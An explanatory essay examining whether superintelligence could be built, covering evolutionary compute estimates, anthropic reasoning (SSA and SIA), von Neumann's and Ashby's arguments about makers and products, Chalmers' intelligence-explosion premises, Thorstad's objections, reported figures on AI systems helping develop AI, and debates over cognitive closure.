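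Power is also an obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, or roughly 1,100 watts per H100. At the same efficiency, 10^31 FLOP per second would take about sixty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Physics allows far better efficiency. At Carlsmith's stricter limit of 10^19 FLOP per second for 20 watts, 10^31 FLOP per second would need 20 trillion watts, about as much as humanity uses now. The top of the range, 10^44, would need about half the output of the Sun. No human engineer will have that much power this century, but a civilisation that could use most of the energy of its star might be able to repeat the evolution of nervous systems by brute force.

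An engineer could also need less trial and error than evolution did, because natural selection is not directed at intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and can slow an animal's growth, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much selection acts on immune systems and parasites as they adapt to each other, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could select only for reasoning, make the tests gradually harder, and judge a candidate on a short test instead of its whole life.

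Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Savings of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce their range to 10^26 to 10^39 FLOP per second, which is still more than all the AI chips in the world could deliver together. Savings of 25 would reduce it to 10^6 to 10^19, and LineShine could reach most of that range.

The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Animals evolved in the real world, which did not have to be computed, whereas simulating it down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation. An engineer would probably do better with a simple environment designed to reward abstract reasoning. Robots could learn in the real world, but they could not speed it up, so repeating important evolutionary steps might take them millions of years. That would be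 too slow for a forecast about this century, but not for the claim about cosmic timescales. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that reducing the computation required can make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed, at least for the near future, and rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

### How engineers avoided the search

Researchers built the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 with machine learning, without re-running evolution. Chalmers had listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to AI. To build such a system, researchers choose the general structure of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a text. The training program then uses calculus to work out how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction's error, and adjusts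 all the weights at once to reduce it.

An evolutionary algorithm has to try changes to find out which ones help. Testing each of a billion weights separately would take a billion trials, but calculus gives the same information with a few times the computation of a single prediction. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A computer running for a year at 10^31 FLOP per second would do about 3 × 10^38, or 600 billion times as much.

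These systems are not yet human-level AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from November 2026 in which the institute tested six models, including two of the most capable, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. But the systems provide some of the outside evidence required for the argument from problem difficulty, because they show that engineers can produce many human abilities with far less computation than evolution used.

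AI systems that learn from text written by humans depend on minds that evolution had already produced, so their success is weak evidence that engineers could create intelligence with no example to learn from. But engineers never have to do that, because any technological species has its own minds to learn from, and probably records of what they have thought.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution did not produce intelligence on Earth by a fluke. *Observer selection effects* describes luck that might have been involved, including a moon that stabilises Earth, a giant planet that deflects comets, and an extremely unlikely chemical coincidence that produced cells.

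An observation selection effect would hide any luck involved in the evolution of human intelligence. Shulman shows this by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, humans would probably find no animals that use it, so bats are good evidence that it is not extremely hard. The same reasoning does not work for intelligence, because humans would find that it had evolved on their planet even if it had evolved nowhere else.

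Luck would also increase the computation needed to re-run evolution. If one living planet in a thousand produces human-level intelligence, an engineer would have to simulate about a thousand planets to expect one success, which adds three orders of magnitude to the estimate. Under Hard Intelligence, luck would add a thousand orders of magnitude, and the half of a star's output that was enough for one planet would be far too little. Some later AI forecasts treat the computation that evolution performed as an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI, mostly without allowing for luck.

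The correction applies only to luck in steps that an engineer has to repeat. Shulman points out that nobody needs to design multicellular life to build AI, since computers already exist. If the origin of life was the only rare event, intelligent species would be rare, but the evolution of their brains could still be a good guide to how hard AI is to build.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

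Two rules give conflicting answers about what people can learn from their own existence. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were random members of their reference class, a set of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. According to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss.

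God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, and numbers the rooms from 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000. Suppose you know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

An SSA user multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by the fraction of the reference class that would be in her situation. Before she sees her room number, everyone in the class is in her situation on either outcome, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Suppose she then learns that her number is between 1 and 10. If the coin landed heads, everyone has such a number, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred does. The probability of heads is now

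(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

An SIA user multiplies each outcome's prior probability by the *number* of observers in her situation. Before she sees her room number, there are ten such observers if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once she learns that her room number is between 1 and 10, there are ten people in her situation either way, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

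| Probability of heads | Before seeing the room number | After seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA result depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people in rooms 1 to 10, learning the room number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. SIA avoids this problem because the choice of class cancels out. A larger class makes a hypothesis more likely by adding observers, but it reduces the share of observers in any particular situation by the same factor.

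Shulman mentions collective betting as one reason to accept SIA. Suppose everyone bets a dollar on tails at even odds before looking at the room number. They win $1,000 between them if the coin lands tails and lose only $10 if it lands heads. As a group, they do better by betting as if tails were much more likely. But this works only if the aim is to maximise total winnings. The average person wins a dollar on tails and loses a dollar on heads, so anyone who cares about the average has no reason to prefer tails.

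### What SIA implies about evolution

If evolution produces human-level intelligence on most living planets rather than on one in 10^1000, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us. An SIA user who initially thought the two cases equally likely should therefore consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. If biologists found evidence favoring Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, the ratio would fall only to 10^976. Shulman and Bostrom say that an SIA user should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

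The self-indication assumption (SIA) does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved much sooner, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet with a history like Earth's. Because we see no sign of aliens, SIA also favours explanations in which civilisations are common but do not spread.

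A further complication is that advanced civilisations might run computer simulations containing conscious beings with experiences like ours. Those beings could vastly outnumber everyone else, so SIA raises even a small initial probability that we are simulated to near certainty. The number of observers would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations control. Once civilisations are common enough to control most of those resources, making intelligence easier to evolve would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

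Many people find it unacceptable that the self-indication assumption (SIA) can settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The standard example of this problem is the presumptuous philosopher. Two physical theories fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells physicists not to bother running the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

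The problem is worse if the universe might be infinite. Shulman and Bostrom note that if one gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like oneself, SIA makes that universe certain. The presumptuous philosopher is just as confident with finite numbers, so defenders of SIA cannot fully answer the objection by pointing out that infinity also causes trouble for other theories of probability. Some philosophers accept the result, and for them the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve is secure. Anyone who rejects SIA needs other evidence for that premise.

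### Why SSA leads to the fossil record

If the SSA reference class is intelligent beings, then under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not favour either hypothesis.

This holds only if the universe is large enough to contain intelligent beings on both hypotheses. With 10^20 living planets, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly leave the universe empty. SSA rules out empty universes, since someone is there to do the reasoning, so the existence of even one civilisation would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. But if the universe is infinite, or vastly larger than the part we can see, intelligent beings exist somewhere on either hypothesis, and their existence is no longer evidence against Hard Intelligence.

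Evolutionary history can still help an SSA user, because observers do not need every trait that evolved on their planet. Suppose echolocation, the sonar that bats use, evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. In one version of this approach, which Shulman calls "SSA-civs", one reasons as if Earth were a random planet among those with civilisations, then asks which theory of evolution best predicts what Earth is like.

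Evidence about how hard it was to evolve the traits that led to humans comes from when those traits appeared and whether they also evolved in other lineages. Octopuses and crows, for example, evolved complex learning and memory separately from the ancestors of humans. Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve, especially after the first nervous systems appeared. There could still be a difficult step between a crow's intelligence and a human's.

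### How a lucky step could stay hidden

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes how a lucky step could fit an evolutionary record that otherwise looks gradual. In its model, intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection can improve little by little, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity. At first, a crude substitute does the job of the hard part, and animals become more intelligent as the easy part develops. Then the hard part appears by sheer luck and replaces the substitute.

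The hard part could be small. A chance of one in 10^1000 is the chance of guessing about 3,300 binary digits correctly. Each letter of DNA is worth two binary digits, so this is the same as guessing about 1,700 letters, roughly the number that encode a protein in an ordinary gene. But the odds are this low only if every letter has to be exactly right and a partly correct version is useless. Real genes are rarely like this, since many variants work and selection can improve them gradually, and the model gives no reason to expect a step this improbable. Shulman argues from the timing of evolution that there has probably been no more than one hard step since the first primates, though one would be enough for the model.

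If there was such a step, engineers trying to discover the hard part by blind search would almost certainly fail. But they could study it instead, because every member of their species would have a working copy. Chalmers describes one way to do this, which is to emulate a brain neuron by neuron. The difficulty of emulation doesn't depend on how many planets evolution needed to produce the brain. Hard Intelligence would make technological species extraordinarily rare, but any that did arise might still be able to build human-level AI.

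## Whether a mind can build one more capable than itself

Many people feel that a maker cannot build a machine more capable than itself. If so, however many species tried, none could build superintelligence without already being superintelligent. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby describes this objection in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) as the claim that a device can select only what its designer has made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can".

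### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that living things reproduce and their descendants have become far more complicated over evolutionary time, while machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. To build another machine, a machine seems to need a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so each product should be simpler than its maker.

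Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved an object's activities are, not how intricate its structure is. He imagined a container full of simple floating parts, such as girders, switches and muscles that contract when stimulated. A machine made of these parts picks up others and joins them. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and a copier, which duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. If the instructions describe the constructor and the copier, the pair can build another pair and give it a copy of the instructions. Because the copier duplicates the instructions, they don't have to describe themselves, which would require a description of that description, and so on forever. Later machines inherit any change in the instructions, including changes that make the machines more complicated.

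Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum size below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above it, a machine can build others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no proper measure of complication. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) defines such a measure, called generation rank, and proves that rank falls from parent to descendant in most cases and that a threshold exists.

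Von Neumann's argument removes the general objection that a product must be simpler than its maker. But a more complicated product is not necessarily more intelligent, and most random changes to instructions make the result worse. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, lecture notes from Binghamton University, he thought self-copying was trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to know how complex a system must be to evolve. Evolution also needs a way to select the better variants.

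### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby treats intelligence as the ability to select a right answer from many wrong ones. Producing candidate answers is easy. He calculates that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as binary code, spell out any given 13-symbol equation over a hundred thousand times a second. This does not make the air intelligent, because the collisions spell out false equations just as often.

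Selecting one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂ N bits. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so his one-bit choice has produced a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

The extra bits come from the directory, which somebody else compiled. Likewise, a stoker can power a whole factory by shovelling coal into a furnace, because most of the energy comes from the coal and not from his muscles. An introduction to a reprint of Ashby's papers applies the same idea to machines that learn, explaining that the true designer of such a machine is the person who made it together with the environment that sends it information.

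Ashby had built a small example called the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of components that affected one another, with four needles showing their state. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine switched at random among about 300,000 combinations of internal settings until it found one that worked. Ashby had specified the result but not the combination that would achieve it.

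AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a similar way but with a far better search method. Its engineers gave it the rules, which determine who has won, and a procedure for adjusting its network after games against itself. It became far stronger than the engineers, who understood the procedure but did not need to play well, know what a strong position looks like, or understand the strategy it found.

### What the builder has to be able to check

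A builder who uses search or learning therefore needs a test that distinguishes better designs from worse ones, but not a blueprint. The test also has to reward partial progress, or the search will take too long. Ashby describes a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. A builder who can test only complete combinations has 100^1000 to search through. If each component can be tested separately, the builder needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems lie between these extremes.

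A builder's test for comparing designs doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the builder can identify the better of two designs only 51% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 10,000 comparisons will be right about 98% of the time. But repetition does not remove a systematic error. If the builder consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, the search for better designs will find machines that give confident answers, and a longer search will make the problem worse.

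Many tests do not rely on the builder's judgement. A bridge stands or falls, and anyone who can multiply can check the proposed factors of a large number, even if no human could have found them. Checking is harder when results take a long time to appear, as with a constitution meant to keep a society stable for 500 years. A long-lived civilisation could wait, but waiting would not help builders who could not recognise success. Someone who cannot tell good philosophy from bad, for example, cannot train a better philosopher by marking its essays. A machine might still become good at philosophy if abilities it learned elsewhere carried over.

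### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could repeat the process, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

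His definition compares the machine with individual humans, but humans build computers in large teams, using knowledge that a civilisation has accumulated. A machine could be cleverer than every engineer and still be a worse designer than all of them working together. Copying the machine could produce a million workers, which would help close this gap.

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three premises, each with the condition that no defeater, such as a disaster or a ban, intervenes:

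1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is his term for superintelligence.

The evolutionary argument is part of the case for premise 1. Premise 2 depends on whether someone builds AI by an *extendible* method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce cleverer children. Emulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. He also expects that emulated brains could help researchers find an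 extendible method, even if emulation is not one itself.

Someone could reject premise 2 by claiming that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached the maximum, since physics allows for intelligence far greater than the brain's.

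He adds that the process need not start at the human level. A much less intelligent system would be enough if it could design a slightly better one that could do the same. Humans are the clearest example of a system able to start such a sequence, though simpler ones might also be able to.

### Three ways the sequence could go

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. Let f(c) be the capability of the best machine that a builder with capability c can build. If humans have capability c₀, the best machine they can build has capability c₁ = f(c₀). The best machine it can build has capability c₂ = f(c₁), and so on.

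Suppose that humans, whose capability is c₀, can build a machine with a greater capability, c₁ = f(c₀), and that better builders can always build better machines. Since c₁ is greater than c₀, f(c₁) is greater than f(c₀), so c₂ is greater than c₁. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, so Good's argument shows, on these assumptions, that each machine can build a better one. But it does not show that an explosion will follow, because the improvements could become so small that capability never passes some ceiling.

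Chalmers rules this out with his *proportionality thesis*, which states that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For the first step, this means

f(c₁) / f(c₀) ≥ c₁ / c₀.

If the first machine is δ times as capable as humans, each machine can then build one at least δ times as capable as itself, and after n generations capability reaches at least δⁿ times the human level.

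The table shows what happens for four choices of f, with human capability set to 1. Chalmers suggests 100 times the human level as an example threshold for superintelligence.

| Case | f(c) | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | 1.1c | 1.10 | 2.59 | 117 | None |
| Gains that shrink slowly | 1.1c^0.98 | 1.10 | 2.39 | 20.7 | 117 |
| Gains that shrink quickly | 1.1c^0.5 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
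| No gain | c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With steady gains of 10%, capability passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. When gains shrink quickly, each is about half the previous one, much like the 10%, 5% and 2.5% that Chalmers uses to illustrate diminishing returns. Capability then levels off 21% above the human level, and another billion years of work would not raise it further. When gains shrink slowly, capability still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is more than 100 times the human level. Diminishing returns therefore rule out superintelligence only if they set in quickly enough.

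Capability can also grow without limit, but too slowly to matter, when each gain is smaller than the last. Suppose the nth generation's gain is 10% divided by n, so that successive gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%. Capability eventually exceeds any given level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10^19 to increase a hundredfold. At one generation a day, the hundredfold increase would take over ten million times the present age of the universe.

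With no gain, builders can make their equals but nothing better. They might still make many copies and run them faster, which would give them some of the advantages of superintelligence. The result can also depend on where the sequence begins. If f(c) = c², a builder at 0.9 produces machines at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, while a builder at 1.1 produces machines at 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14, and the gains keep growing. This is von Neumann's threshold applied to intelligence instead of complication. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists for building minds, or which side of it humans are on.

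None of these numbers is a forecast, partly because intelligence has no natural unit. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. But whether a sequence ever reaches superintelligence does not depend on the scale, because changing the scale rescales both the machines' scores and the threshold. The proportionality thesis is therefore stronger than the cosmic claim requires, since the sequence only has to pass the threshold eventually, in any pattern of steps.

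### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting the growth an intelligence explosion would require. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He says this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026.

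Chalmers gives brief evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average human's, yet this was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and it cannot show that proportionality would hold through many later generations. The example also fails to separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right about this, and Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

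Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end keeping up that pace took eighteen times the research effort. Thorstad thinks the easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, no matter who is working on it, even if machines are better researchers than humans. If so, alien builders would face the same difficulty.

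Diminishing returns matter less when more time is available. Over those 43 years, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If effort had stayed constant, a millionfold improvement would have taken about 190 years rather than 40, and an improvement of a million billion times about 11,500 years rather than 100, if physics allowed it. Nobody knows whether intelligence follows the same pattern as transistors. If it does, diminishing returns would rule out an explosion within a few years but hardly affect a claim about millions of years.

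Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer may still have to wait for a factory to be built. Bottlenecks too affect the date more than the eventual result, unless they are permanent, as a physical limit would be.

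Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Linear progress was also enough for computers to surpass the best human players. The more serious difficulty is that exponential growth in computing power cannot continue forever, although the physical limits are still a long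 way off.

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Bostrom assumes that progress becomes easier as machines become more intelligent. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18 months. He bases the assumption on the historical growth of computing power, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. But effort rose eighteen-fold, which suggests that progress became harder.

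These objections make a rapid explosion less likely, but Thorstad says they do not make one physically impossible. Diminishing returns would refute the cosmic claim only if they stopped progress altogether before it reached superintelligence, and the histories of drugs and transistors do not show that they would.

### AI systems that help to build AI

AI companies now use their own systems to develop new ones, which provides some direct evidence of how well AI can build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for its Claude models. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try. Most of the clearest improvements are in engineering.

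Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company has a commercial interest in them.

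The task suits search unusually well, because a program can time the code and try again within minutes. The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic develops AI 52 times faster. If this kind of work took up half of a project, doing it 52 times faster would make the whole project slightly less than twice as fast. The human figure is for one working day at most, so it doesn't show what a team could achieve in a month.

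Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It took sessions in which a researcher had gone wrong and asked a model to choose the next step from just before the mistake. Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the test included only sessions where the researcher's choice had turned out badly, a model could score 64% and still have worse judgement than the researcher overall.

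According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary on the report, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. Code per employee had risen eightfold by 2026. These are also Anthropic's own figures, and they measure how much code the company produces, not how quickly its models improve. The extra code may include tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

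Some evidence from outside Anthropic also supports its claim that its models are becoming more useful to engineers. METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more, close to the longest METR could measure.

All of this work still takes place inside human organisations, and Anthropic presents it as a possible path to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor. The work shows that machines can make the people who build machines more capable. In the map from c to f(c), the builder is now a human team with AI tools, and their combined capability, c, is rising. The figures cover too short a period to show whether the gains will grow, stay steady or shrink, and none of them measures f directly.

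### From some domains to virtually all

Programs such as AlphaGo Zero are enough to refute the idea that no maker can build something more capable than itself. But superintelligence has to exceed humans in virtually all domains, and the domains where machines moved ahead first are unrepresentative. Board games and code optimisation have clear goals and quick tests, which ordinary jobs often lack.

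Chalmers discusses this problem as a possible lack of correlation between abilities. A machine's programming ability could explode, for example, without a comparable improvement in its ability to make peace or solve social problems. He replies that the machine would not need those abilities, so long as it could create systems that had them. But even a brilliant programmer needs a way to tell whether such a system is getting better in order to create it by search or learning. More programming ability lets the machine try more designs, but does not necessarily make it clearer which one gives the wisest political advice.

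The same kind of neural network can learn to play games, translate and write code, which is some reason to expect that ability will carry over to domains without good tests. People also acquire judgement in such domains, even though evolution selected their ancestors only for survival and reproduction. If ability does not carry over far enough, machines could become vastly better than humans at mathematics and engineering without being superintelligent.

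## Whether a limit on one species is a limit on every mind

If humans could never build superintelligence, however long they tried, the human claim would be false. The every-civilisation claim would also be false if humanity lasted long enough to be a fair test of it. The Earth claim and the cosmic claim could still be true if humans failed because of a limit of their species that another builder might not share.

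Concluding that no mind can do something because humans cannot is a fallacy, which one could call the parochial fallacy. A rat would commit it by concluding that nobody can learn arithmetic because it could not. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* finds similar reasoning in the writers Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, who doubt the risks of AI because of the constraints on evolved brains. The post replies that the trade-offs behind those constraints do not limit artificial minds.

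But even a great variety of minds need not include one that can do what humans cannot. Some tasks, such as building a perpetual motion machine, are impossible for any species. And even if some possible mind could do a task, that mind may never exist. If only a superintelligence could build a superintelligence, nobody could build the first one unless evolution had already produced a superintelligent animal.

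### The case for permanent human limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn (1989) argues that some true theories are permanently beyond human understanding. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. A mind that is closed to a theory may still notice the problem that the theory solves. A creature that could think only of things it had perceived would never conceive of an atom, but it might still be puzzled by the behaviour of matter.

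McGinn's example of human closure is how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this. Introspection cannot reveal P, because it shows people their experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could explain consciousness. Scientists could not infer P from what they observe either, because they need only further physical properties to explain physical data and would never have a reason to introduce P.

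Arias Domínguez (2019) objects in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that this is an intuition, not an argument. That is a little harsh, because McGinn does set out premises. But his main support for the crucial premise, that no spatial property could explain consciousness, is that readers will fail to imagine one that does.

McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some kinds of mind can solve a problem and others cannot, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can. He therefore does not commit the parochial fallacy. Arithmetic, for example, is only relatively closed, because armadillos cannot do it but humans can. A mind that formed all its concepts the way humans form mathematical ones might find the mind-body problem easy, though McGinn says he would not be surprised if the problem were absolutely closed.

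Even if he is right about consciousness, a builder of superintelligence may not need a theory of it, any more than evolution did.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues from biology that the human mind has limits. The genes that enable humans to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that the genes behind human mental abilities likewise rule out others. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Chomsky therefore divides questions into problems, which humans can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot.

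A mystery is always a mystery for some organism. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans can match only with instruments, if at all, and Chomsky says that a differently structured intelligence might regard human mysteries as simple problems. On his view, we should expect other species to have different limits from ours. Every organism has limits, but building superintelligence might still fall within ours. In an essay on chomsky.info (2020), Chomsky recommends pushing against human limits while trying to find out by experiment where they are.

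In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert considers questions that nobody can ask. He compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot wonder about what it does not know. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should leave animals with little more intelligence than they need. Language and other tools strengthen the kinds of thinking humans already do, but Wolpert doubts that they add new kinds.

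Humans can ask how to build superintelligence, but the answer might depend on an idea they could not imagine. In that case, they would try one design after another without success, unaware that they were missing an idea.

### The case against

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), describes humans as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. Chomsky objects to a summary of Deutsch's view according to which a community that keeps inventing and testing explanations has infinite capacities in the long run. He argues that something infinite can still have limits, just as the infinite set of English sentences contains no Greek ones.

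That is a good reply to an argument from infinity alone, but Deutsch also relies on the universality of computation. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and so can a patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper. If every mind is a program, humans could carry out, step by step, whatever any other mind does. The other mind might be much faster or have a better memory, but humans can use machines to increase their own speed and memory. Similarly, someone who speaks only English can describe Greek grammar in English and then learn it.

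Speed is a serious limit without machines. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, a person doing one FLOP every ten seconds would need about 300 million years to work through one second of another mind's activity. A large computer can do the same work in less than a second.

Running a program is also much easier than finding it. A builder could eventually reach any program by testing every possible one in order of length. But the number of programs doubles with each extra binary digit and, as with Dr Ingenia's search, even a computer at Lloyd's limit could not get past about 227 digits, the length of 28 letters of text. Universality means that humans, given enough memory, can run any program that other minds can run. It leaves open whether another species would be better at finding the program in time, or at recognising that it works.

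*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) replies to McGinn by separating two senses of "understand". People are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, and representationally closed to some part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it. People had an intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, although it was false. Quantum mechanics may be a true theory that nobody can grasp intuitively. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately, even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once.

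Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows, at most, that humans are psychologically closed to the theory of consciousness. This is not entirely fair to his 1989 paper, which argues that scientists could never arrive at the theory by inference. But that argument still depends on what people can imagine explaining consciousness, and science has often succeeded with explanations that once seemed unimaginable. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge they have not shown that the human mind can represent everything.

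Chomsky's own history of physics helps their case. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his law of gravitation required it. According to Chomsky, later physicists stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. He regards this as a significant lowering of science's goals. The change matters very little to engineers, who can use Newton's equations to put a satellite in orbit whether or not anyone finds gravity conceivable. Building a mind may require even less understanding, since the engineers of AlphaGo Zero did not have to understand the strategy it learned.

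### Individuals, cultures and lineages

"Humans cannot build superintelligence" could mean that no individual can, that no human culture can, or that no descendant of humans ever will. A species can pass one of these limits without passing the next.

Cultures regularly do what no individual could. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The proof fills tens of thousands of pages, far too much for one person to have discovered alone. Writing preserves what each generation learns, and instruments extend the senses. An infrared camera, for example, makes pictures from radiation that people can't see.

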